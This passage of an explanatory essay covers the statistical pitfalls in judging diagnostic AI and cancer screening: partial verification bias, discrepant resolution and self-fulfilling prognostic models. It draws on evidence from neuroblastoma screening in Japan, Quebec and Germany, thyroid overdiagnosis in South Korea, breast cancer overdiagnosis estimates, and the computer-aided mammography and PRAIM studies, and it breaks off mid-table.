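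Follow-up can reveal such cases. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier mammograms found no sign of cancer in 82 of them. A panel would have labelled those 82 normal, but they count as cancer when labels come from follow-up. As in the REDMOD study, some of the tumours may not yet have been present at the time of the scan.

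Only the last standard in the table separates harmful from harmless disease, and studies rarely try to make this distinction. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, found that none of 12 accuracy studies explicitly reported the degree of overdiagnosis.

### When only flagged cases get the decisive test

Doctors seldom biopsy someone whose test is negative. Researchers call the resulting error *partial verification bias*. A hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 1,000 of them from people with cancer, can show its size. In this example, an AI and a group of radiologists each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and they make their mistakes independently.

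| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the scan | 640 | 90 | 730 |
| Only the AI flags it | 160 | 810 | 970 |
| Only the radiologists flag it | 160 | 810 | 970 |
| Neither flags it | 40 | 7,290 | 7,330 |

If doctors biopsy everyone the AI flags and a random tenth of the rest, they might find 800 cancers in the flagged group and 20 in the sampled tenth. Leaving out the people without a biopsy would then give a sensitivity of 800 ÷ 820, or 98%, which is far too high, and a specificity of 810 ÷ 1,710, or 47%, which is far too low.

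Counting each biopsied person in the second group ten times restores the right answer if doctors chose them at random and the biopsies found enough missed cancers. If doctors biopsied only one in a hundred unflagged people, they would expect to find two cancers but could easily find none or four, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100% or 67%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, concludes that the standard corrections fail when there are few false negatives.

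The problem affects AI research. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that partial verification was the most frequent source of bias, because pathologists could generally confirm only the nodules that surgeons had removed. Giving unflagged people a weaker test only partly solves the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the decisive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers checked whether evidence of a clot appeared later, which could miss a clot that dissolved unnoticed.

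### When experts recheck only the AI's discoveries

Suppose the developer has no biopsies and uses the radiologists' readings as the standard. Of the AI's 1,700 flags, 730 count as correct, or 43%. The developer suspects the radiologists missed some cancers, so it asks a second group of experts to re-examine the 970 scans that only the AI flagged. These experts are as accurate as the first group and make their mistakes independently. They confirm 128 of the 160 cancers among these scans and wrongly call 81 of the 810 healthy people positive.

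The developer counts all 209 reversals in the AI's favour. This makes 939 of the AI's 1,700 flags (55%) appear correct, when the true figure is 47%. The developer can also announce that the AI found 209 cancers that radiologists missed, although 81 of those people are healthy and nobody has looked for cancers that the AI missed. If the experts had re-examined the 970 scans that only the radiologists flagged, they would have confirmed 209 of those as well.

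Telling the experts which scans the AI flagged could lead them to wrongly confirm more of its flags. If this doubled their false confirmations to 162, 60% of the AI's flags would appear correct.

In a fair review, the reviewers examine a random tenth of each of the four groups, with the 1,000 scans mixed together and no indication of who flagged them. With a decisive test, they would expect to find 64 cancers among the scans both flagged, 16 in each of the two groups where the AI and the radiologists disagreed, and 4 among those neither flagged. The AI and the radiologists would each have flagged 80 of the 100 cancers, which matches their true sensitivity of 80% and removes the AI's supposed advantage.

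If the reviewers are only as good as the original radiologists, they will still confirm about 21 scans in each group of disagreements, so the tie will remain visible. But they will also call about 76 scans positive among the 733 that neither the AI nor the original radiologists flagged, when only 4 of those show cancer. Blinding and random sampling make the comparison fair but don't correct the reviewers' errors. If the reviewers share the original radiologists' blind spots, they will also reject genuine discoveries by the AI.

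The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) rejects *discrepant resolution*, which means rechecking only the disagreements between two tests and then revising the scores. In its example of 220 people, a new test and an older one agree 95.9% of the time. Rechecking both kinds of disagreement with a third test raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. The revised table implies a sensitivity of 98%, but the true figure is 86%, because both tests were wrong about seven people whom nobody rechecked. Even replacing the third test with a coin flip would raise the agreement, because only the disagreements can be changed. The FDA recommends applying the reference standard to a random sample of the agreements too.

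Researchers still use versions of the practice. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested only the samples on which they disagreed, and rescored both against the majority of the three results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) took a sounder approach by investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings without changing the original scores. It is just as tempting to recheck the answer key to a physics problem only when an AI's answer differs from it, and then rescore the AI.

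Agreement between an AI and experts is weak evidence of correctness if they tend to fail on the same cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) gave six dermatologists 190 images of skin lesions that a set of AI models had all misclassified, and 80 that the models had all classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.08 on the images the models had misclassified and 0.61 on the others.

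Cino and colleagues regard image quality as a primary cause, but the dermatologists identified only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Many of the other difficult images may not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Some labels may also be wrong, since choosing images on which every model contradicts the label tends to pick out labelling errors.

### An attempt to count overdiagnosis in sepsis

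Measuring overdiagnosis usually takes years of follow-up. Fedyukova, Pires and Capurro (2021), in *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis*, tried to estimate it while a model was still in development. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, usually resolves or kills during a hospital stay, so the outcome is known quickly.

The researchers trained a model on the first 24 hours of data from 39,216 stays in intensive care, 1,988 of which met the definition of sepsis. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. They then took 680 patients with sepsis and 741 without it, all of whom the model had classified correctly, and grouped them by the sequence of tests and treatments they received. They reasoned that if patients with sepsis had the same course and outcomes as similar patients without it, the diagnosis might not have mattered.

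In two of the 24 groups, most patients did not have sepsis, and those who did had neither significantly worse organ function nor a significantly higher death rate. The researchers counted the 29 patients with sepsis in these groups, 4.3% of the 680, as possible cases of overdiagnosis.

The figure is very uncertain because a comparison of small groups can miss a large difference. With 15 septic patients and 40 others, true death rates of 30% and 15% would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. The patients had also been treated, and antibiotics may have saved some of the 29. If so, their good outcomes resulted from the diagnosis and don't show that it was unnecessary. Fedyukova and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of treatment outcomes were limited. Their study offers a way to look for suspicious cases, but 4.3% is not a reliable estimate of the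 overdiagnosis rate.

### Training on disagreement or on outcomes

In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch suggest changing the labels by having a diverse panel of pathologists examine every biopsy used for training. The label would be "cancer" if all agreed it was cancer, "not cancer" if all agreed it was not, and a third category if they disagreed. Doctors could then discuss less invasive treatment with patients in the third category.

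This would stop a model from treating borderline cases as settled. However, a tumour can be dangerous even when experts disagree about it. For example, the slide on which two of Elmore's three specialists missed an area of invasion would have gone into the middle category. Experts can also be unanimous about a cancer that will never grow, because such a cancer can look unmistakable under the microscope.

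Some systems use uncertainty to decide which cases to refer to experts. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that decides the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to radiologists. The University of Surrey's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a method that learns when to defer to pathologists without overloading them. These systems can reduce errors relative to the labels, but a model can still be confident, and match the label, when it flags a tumour that would never harm the patient.

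The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* quotes a more radical proposal from the researcher Ziad Obermeyer, which is to "train the algorithm to replicate patient outcomes" instead of human judgement. It also reports that Australian researchers suggested using autopsies and trials of watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor a disease without treating it immediately.

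The main objection is that treatment changes the outcomes. Suppose one kind of tumour kills 90% of patients without surgery and 5% with it, while another kind kills nobody. If surgeons remove every tumour, a model trained on deaths will rate both kinds as low-risk. Doctors who then withheld surgery from patients rated low-risk would let many people with the first kind die.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that checking the model's accuracy afterwards may not reveal such harm. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival and lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better.

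Put invented numbers on this, with equally many patients of each kind:

| Share alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Model's area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because following its advice has killed a fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours. Conversely, a model that correctly identifies people at high risk may become less accurate once doctors treat them successfully.

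Developers can record treatments and try to estimate what would have happened without them, but doctors choose treatments for reasons the records may not contain. Watchful waiting avoids part of the problem, though doctors mostly offer it to patients whose tumours already look safe. Autopsies can supply examples of tumours in people who died of something else, but few examples of dangerous tumours that treatment cured.

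## Records of whole populations with and without screening

Once doctors have treated a cancer, nobody can tell how that patient would have fared without treatment. Comparing whole populations partly solves this problem. If one region screens and a similar region does not, the second shows roughly how many cancers would have caused symptoms in the first without screening, and how many people would have died of them. Epidemiologists have made such comparisons for a childhood cancer in Japan, Canada and Germany, and have tracked thyroid cancer in South Korea during a rapid increase in testing. Doctors in Japan and South Korea later cut back on screening, so researchers could also see what happened afterwards.

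### Urine tests for neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve cells that mostly affects young children, looked like an ideal target for screening. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that about 90% of children with symptoms have raised levels of certain substances in their urine, and that doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months. *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* (Testing Treatments) puts five-year survival at only around 55% for children diagnosed between the ages of one and four. The test was also cheap and needed only a wet nappy as a sample.

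Japan began testing infants for neuroblastoma in Kyoto in 1973 and extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, describes an encouraging early result from Kyoto, where patients' survival rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. In the first three years of national screening, doctors diagnosed 337 infants, 97% of whom were alive in 1990.

These are survival rates, so lead time, length bias and harmless cases can all inflate them. Harmless cases were a particular concern because neuroblastoma is one of the few cancers that sometimes disappear without treatment. An Australian specialist re-analysed the early Japanese results, counting survival from birth instead of from diagnosis, and found no difference between screened and unscreened infants. New South Wales then abandoned its plan to screen.

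Two large studies compared screened children with children elsewhere. *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma* (Woods, Tuchman and colleagues) covered every child born in Quebec over five years. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) describes a study that offered a test at a later age in six German states and used the other ten as controls. *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) reported the final German results 20 years after the screening ended. The Quebec death rate below comes from the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, and the final German death rate comes from Woods.

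| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Children offered the test | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Age at test | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Share tested | 91% and 74% | 61% |
| Cancers found by screening | 43 | 149 |
| All diagnoses | 118, against 54.5 expected | 13.4 per 100,000 births, against 9.3 in the control states |
| Advanced disease | 22 cases after age one, against 14.4 expected | 3.7 stage 4 cases per 100,000 screened, against 3.8 |
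| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 1.11 times the rate in Ontario | 3.5 per 100,000 births, against 3.8 |

Stage 4 cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. In both places, screening increased diagnoses without reducing advanced disease or deaths. Schilling and colleagues estimated that 7 in every 100,000 screened children were overdiagnosed, or about 103 of the 149 children whose cancers the test found.

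The German figures also show how misleading survival rates can be. At the time of the 2002 report, 98% of the children whose cancers were found by screening were still alive, compared with 75% of those diagnosed after a negative test. Yet the death rate was 1.3 per 100,000 among all screened children and 1.2 in the control states.

The death rates are less conclusive than they look, because the disease is rare. The 95% confidence interval for the Quebec ratio runs from 0.64 to 1.92. The final German rates imply about 90 and 80 deaths, which by a rough calculation is compatible with anything from a third fewer deaths to a quarter more. The figures for advanced disease strengthen the case against screening, because a test that saves lives by finding dangerous cancers early should reduce the number found late.

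The Quebec researchers could explain why this did not happen. Stored urine samples confirmed that 49 of the 52 children who developed neuroblastoma after normal tests had levels of the marker substances too low to detect. Woods adds that the aggressive tumours may grow too quickly for a test to catch, or resist treatment even when small. The test mostly found a milder form of the disease, which would have gone away without treatment or responded well to treatment later.

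However, screening does not explain the whole rise in Quebec. There were 63.5 more cases than expected, but the test found only 43. The other 75 cases were found through symptoms, and they alone exceed the 54.5 cases expected in total. The expected number came from American registries, so Quebec may simply have had more neuroblastoma or counted it more completely. Woods mentions considerable advertising for the programme, which could also have made parents and doctors more alert. Woods also says that incidence took three years to fall after screening ended. Screening explains the increase in Germany better. Participants had 6.4 more cases per 100,000 births than the control states. Since 61% of children took part, this should add 3.9 cases per 100,000 across the screened states, close to the 4.1 that Berthold and colleagues observed.

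Three of the 149 German children diagnosed through screening died, and Science News' *No benefit from screening* attributes their deaths to complications of treatment. Others had surgery and chemotherapy for tumours that might have disappeared without treatment. Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment between 1989 and 2002 by testing screening before adopting it.

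### Japan stops screening

After the Quebec and German results, a Japanese health ministry committee recommended in 2003 that screening stop, and the national programme ended in 2004. If the programme had been saving lives, deaths should have risen within a few years. The National Cancer Institute describes a study covering 1993 to 2014 in which diagnoses in infants dropped markedly after screening stopped, while death rates stayed very similar in every age group.

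Some Japanese researchers still think the programme worked. Hisashige followed 4.31 million children, 86% of whom had been screened, in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* (2014). The death rate from neuroblastoma was 45% lower among the screened children, and the rate of advanced disease between the ages of one and four was 60% lower. Hisashige argues that Quebec used a less accurate test than Japan and the German control group was badly chosen.

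The objection to the Quebec test is reasonable, but the German study used the more accurate method and also found no benefit. Hisashige's own comparison depends on 17 deaths among the small minority of children whose parents did not take up a free test. Katanoda suspects that such children were more likely to die of other causes too. Researchers planned to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but the ministry refused them access to the death certificates.

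If screening had cut participants' death rate by 45%, the halt should have raised neuroblastoma deaths across the country by about 60%, unless treatment improved enough at the same time to hide the rise. No such rise appeared. Even by Hisashige's figures, screening produced about six extra diagnoses for each death it prevented.

The evidence on advanced disease is less consistent. Yoneda, Tajiri and colleagues (2016), in *Incidence of stage IV neuroblastoma patients 2-5 years of age was increased*, reported more stage 4 disease in this age group after screening stopped. *Neuroblastoma trends in Osaka, Japan, and Great Britain 1970-1994* found no fall in metastatic disease among older children when screening began in Osaka, although diagnoses in infants rose from 25.9 to 240.2 per million.

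Testing at six months may have been too early to catch the dangerous tumours. Osaka prefecture tested children at 18 months from 2004 to 2017. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area* (Yamamichi, Yoneda and colleagues, 2021) reports that 85 of 142,423 children tested positive and 14 had neuroblastoma. The disease was very low-risk in 12 of them and high-risk in two. The researchers concluded that the programme did not find dangerous cases efficiently. They had no unscreened group, so they could not establish whether early diagnosis helped the two high-risk children.

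### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched national screening for other cancers in 1999. Thyroid screening was never part of an official programme, but clinics began offering a thyroid ultrasound for an extra $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose fifteenfold from 1993, while the death rate stayed stable. Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote the study that drew attention to the rise, argued that if screening were saving lives, the death rate would fall or rise more slowly, "but not stay perfectly flat".

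Between 1999 and 2008, the incidence of thyroid cancer in South Korea rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, examined the medical records of 5,796 patients to find out where the extra cases came from. Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase. Cancer that had spread to distant organs hardly increased.

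However, more than half of the increase was in "regional" cancers, which had grown slightly beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes. Doctors usually read such spread as a sign of danger, but regional cancers rose eightfold without a matching rise in deaths. An evaluator who counted them as late-stage disease would have concluded that a real epidemic was under way.

Nearly all patients had treatment, and about two-thirds had radical surgery that left them needing thyroid hormone for life. Among more than 15,000 patients who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism (damage to the glands that control calcium) and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

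In 2014 a group of Korean doctors appealed to the public in print and on television not to have thyroid ultrasound screening. According to the medical news site MDedge, the number of thyroid operations fell by 35% in the following year. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, give national figures:

| | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
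| Patients diagnosed | 128,909 | 82,464 | −36% |
| Of these, operated on within four months | 116,556 | 71,874 | −38% |

The decline had other causes besides the appeal, because incidence had already peaked in 2012. Oh and colleagues point to Korean guidelines from 2010 that advised against needle biopsy of most nodules smaller than 5 mm. They also suggest that years of screening had left fewer undiagnosed tumours to find. The decline did not last. *Contents analysis of thyroid cancer-related information uploaded to YouTube by physicians* reports that thyroid cancer was again the country's most common cancer by 2019, with mortality unchanged. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* counts 35,440 cases in 2023, compared with about 43,000 a year at the peak.

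The death rate also changed somewhat. Oh and colleagues found that it began to fall in 2002 among men and in 2004 among women, and that distant-stage cancer began to fall in 2010. They see this order of events as a possible sign that screening was catching some cancers before they spread. But better treatment could also have reduced deaths, and the death rate kept falling after diagnoses dropped.

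*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years among patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. The researchers suspect that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous cancers.

Their rate divides deaths by the number of patients, though, not by the whole population. If doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the death rate among the remaining patients will rise even if the number of deaths stays the same. Halving the number of patients this way would double the rate, which explains part of the rise but not all. The patients diagnosed in 2018 were also followed for less than two years, the period when people with very advanced cancer are most likely to die. Comparing deaths within a year of diagnosis removes this problem.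 On that measure, patients diagnosed in 2015–2018 did about as badly as those diagnosed in 2005–2011, and only the patients from the peak years did better. We would expect this pattern if harmless cases were most common in the peak years, but it does not rule out some missed cancers.

### Reading incidence against mortality

A steep rise in diagnoses of a cancer with no change in deaths suggests overdiagnosis. For example, a country's yearly diagnoses might rise from 100 to 400 while yearly deaths stay at 20. But other combinations of events can produce the same pattern.

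| What happened | Diagnoses | Advanced cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Screening finds 300 harmless cancers | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| The real disease becomes four times as common, and treatment cuts its death rate by three-quarters | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| The real disease doubles, and screening halves advanced cases and deaths but also finds 200 harmless cancers | 400 | 30 | 20 |

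An evaluator can identify the third row as a real epidemic by counting advanced cases, but that count can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, in which screening saves 20 lives a year. To tell those two apart, the evaluator needs an unscreened population that shows whether the disease was becoming more common anyway.

In South Korea the fourth explanation is unlikely, because a growing risk and a growing benefit would have to cancel out year after year. It also does not explain why diagnoses fell by a third within a few years in almost every age group, since the causes of a cancer rarely change that fast. Oh and colleagues found no significant change in anaplastic thyroid cancer, the most aggressive type, while total diagnoses rose and fell. Together with the Finnish autopsy findings, this evidence makes overdiagnosis by far the best explanation for most of the increase.

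Falling deaths can make screening look more effective than it is. Neuroblastoma deaths declined in Japan during the screening years, and some researchers credited the programme. But the National Cancer Institute notes that deaths also declined in countries without screening, probably because treatment had improved.

Five-year survival is a much poorer guide than either incidence or mortality. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) compared American figures for the 20 most common solid tumours between 1950 and 1995. Survival improved for all 20, yet mortality rose for eight. Changes in survival had zero correlation with changes in mortality. Survival tended to improve more for cancers whose incidence had risen more, as it would if doctors were finding additional harmless or early cases.

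### Counting the excess

*Excess incidence* is the number of additional cases diagnosed in a screened group compared with a similar unscreened one. Researchers use it to estimate overdiagnosis because a cancer that screening only finds earlier will eventually be diagnosed in the unscreened group too, while an overdiagnosed cancer will not. The estimate is valid only if the two groups have the same underlying risk, their registries are equally complete, the unscreened group stays unscreened, and counting continues until the lead time has run out.

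In a hypothetical example, two groups of women would each have 300 cancers a year that cause symptoms. One group has a perfect yearly test for 20 years, which finds every cancer exactly three years early and finds no harmless ones. The first test brings forward three years of diagnoses, or 900 cases.

| Years since screening began | Diagnoses with screening | Diagnoses without | Apparent excess |
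|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 60% |
| 10 | 3,900 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 20, when screening stops | 6,900 | 6,000 | 15% |
| 23 | 6,900 | 6,900 | 0% |

Nobody is overdiagnosed, but an analyst who stopped counting after ten years would report 30% overdiagnosis. The excess disappears only in the three years after the last test, when the screened group has no new diagnoses and the unscreened group catches up. If the test had also found 300 harmless tumours, a 4% excess would remain permanently.

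Real lead times vary, so a few years of extra follow-up are not enough. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, 8% exceed ten years. If an AI doubled the mean to eight years, 29% would. But during a long follow-up, unscreened people may start having tests, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

Neuroblastoma suits this method unusually well because more than 90% of children with the disease have symptoms by the age of six. Berthold and colleagues could therefore count cases up to that age and be fairly sure that the control states had diagnosed the cases that screening would only have found earlier. This is harder with breast cancer, which can appear at any time over several decades.

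### The dispute over breast cancer

Published estimates of the share of breast cancers that are overdiagnosed range from about 4% or less to more than a third. In a well-known 2012 study, Archie Bleyer and Gilbert Welch used American cancer registries to argue for a high figure. Over three decades in which mammography became routine, early-stage diagnoses among women aged 40 and over rose from 112 to 234 per 100,000 a year. Late-stage diagnoses fell only from 102 to 94, although they should have fallen by about as much as early-stage diagnoses rose if screening had only found the same cancers earlier. After allowing for hormone therapy and a small rise in underlying risk, Bleyer and Welch estimated that 31% of the breast cancers diagnosed in 2008 were overdiagnosed.

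Their critics replied that breast cancer would have become much more common over those decades even without screening. A simple calculation from the same four rates shows that the assumed growth rate matters a great deal. It compares the 328 cases per 100,000 observed at the end with the number expected if the original 214 had grown steadily for 30 years.

| Assumed yearly growth without screening | Expected cases per 100,000 | Excess, as a share of diagnoses |
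|---|---|---|
| None | 214 | 35% |
| 0.5% | 249 | 24% |
| 1.0% | 288 | 12% |
| 1.3% | 315 | 4% |

Mark Helvie and colleagues argued in 2014 that incidence would have grown by 1.3% a year without screening, based on the trend before mammography. At that rate late-stage cancer would have risen to about 150 per 100,000, so screening had cut it by more than a third. Bleyer and Welch used 0.25% a year, the growth they saw in women under 40, who rarely have mammograms. Both choices are defensible, but the earlier trend may not have continued, and younger women may not share the risks of older women. Nobody can observe the growth that would have occurred without screening, and this uncertainty alone accounts for almost the whole range of estimates.

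The two camps also disagree about lead time. Those who favour low figures point out that many high estimates compare only women of screening age, so they include the cancers that screening brought forward but miss the later fall in diagnoses among women too old for screening. De Gelder and colleagues (2011) modelled the Dutch programme and found that apparent overdiagnosis peaked at 11.4% while the programme was expanding, then fell to 2.8% once it was established.

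Those who favour high estimates of overdiagnosis distrust the models used to correct for lead time, because harmless cancers inflate the sojourn times that the models estimate. Subtracting the estimated lead time can therefore also subtract some of the overdiagnosis.

Part of the gap comes from differences in definition. Suppose screening a group of women overdiagnoses 300 cancers. That is 10% of 3,000 screen-detected cancers, 5% of 6,000 cancers expected during the screening years, and 2.5% of 12,000 expected over the women's remaining lives. In the Dutch model, the estimate for 2006 ranged from 2.8% to 9.7% depending on the denominator alone. Estimates also depend on whether researchers count ductal carcinoma in situ. Jørgensen and Gøtzsche (2009) estimated an excess of 52% in countries with organised screening when they included it, and 35% for invasive cancer alone.

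Randomised trials avoid the argument about background growth because randomisation gives both groups the same underlying risk. The Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening (2012) used three trials that did not invite the control group for screening at the end of the trial. It estimated overdiagnosis at 11% of the cancers diagnosed from the first invitation to the end of follow-up, and 19% of those diagnosed during the screening period. These are probably the most trustworthy estimates, although they come from few trials and some women in the control groups had mammograms. The trials used film mammography from the 1970s and 1980s, so the share of cancers that are overdiagnosed could be higher with an AI that picks up fainter signs.

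## Detection aids and new tests observed in routine use

Population records can also show what happens when an existing screening programme adds a detection aid. The longest experience comes from mammography, where American radiologists began using software to look for missed cancers in 1998, long before the current generation of AI. Two large studies of ordinary clinics found no clear benefit.

### Early computer-aided mammography

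The first programs for computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether a mark needed follow-up. The FDA approved CAD after promising studies of stored films, which mainly measured how many known cancers the software marked. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how quickly CAD spread. In 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015 CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

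In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on screening at 43 mammography centres in three states from 1998 to 2002. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, their records covered more than 222,000 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during the study.

| At the seven centres | Before CAD | With CAD |
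|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Chance could easily explain the small rises in sensitivity and in cancers found, but not the rises in recalls and biopsies. In the bell-curve model used above for REDMOD's radiologists, the average suspicion for women with cancer was 2.15 standard deviations above the average for other women before CAD and 2.13 afterwards. This suggests that the radiologists had lowered their threshold without getting any better at telling the two groups apart.

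The study drew criticism, and other researchers reached a different result. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. A randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), instead compared one reader using CAD with two readers.

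Fenton's seven centres were also early adopters, and in a before-and-after comparison some other change can look like the effect of the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied a later period and many more radiologists. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software does not explain the result.

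With CAD, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.9 without it) but no more invasive cancer (2.9 against 3.0). There were 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 with CAD and 0.62 without it, a difference that chance could explain. If CAD had caught dangerous tumours that radiologists were missing, the rate should have been lower with CAD.

Among the radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and because radiologists may have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms.

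### Why the results on stored films did not carry over

Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would help radiologists find about one more cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who acted on only 1% of those marks might call back another 20 to 40 women. At Fenton's seven centres, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000. The problem is much less obvious in a collection of stored films where half the films show a cancer, because the same software then makes only four to eight false marks for each cancer.

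Radiologists also react to the marks, which a test of the software alone cannot measure. Someone who has dismissed thousands of false marks is likely to dismiss some true ones, and the absence of a mark can be falsely reassuring. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible tumour abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, at least for tumours without calcium deposits.

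Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. The software marks 90, of which she would have found 72 and missed 18, so together they could find 98. But she believes only three of the 18 helpful marks, because they look like all the false ones, and she dismisses three of the eight cancers that only she would have found, because the software didn't mark them. She still finds 80, although the developer can correctly report that the software detects 90% of cancers.

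In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 study, Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies have proved it effective in the real world.

Modern AI reads stored mammograms much better than CAD did, but its results can still change in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over 39 months, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram flagged 43.7%, and the system's specificity was only slightly lower. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

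### The German PRAIM study

In PRAIM, radiologists acted on the AI's output. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a conference discussed it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

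The software, made by Vara, interrupted radiologists far less often than CAD had. It tagged more than half of mammograms as normal, and it showed an alert only when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which is close to the whole estimated gain. However, the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

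The main weakness is that the mammograms were not assigned at random. Radiologists chose whether to read each one in the AI viewer or their usual software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged normal with AI and then switched programs for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult cases. Easy cases therefore made up more of the AI group, where 59.4% of mammograms were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

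This can be misleading. Suppose AI has no effect on detection, and radiologists use it for two-thirds of the tagged mammograms and half of the others.

| | Read with AI | Read without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with or without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
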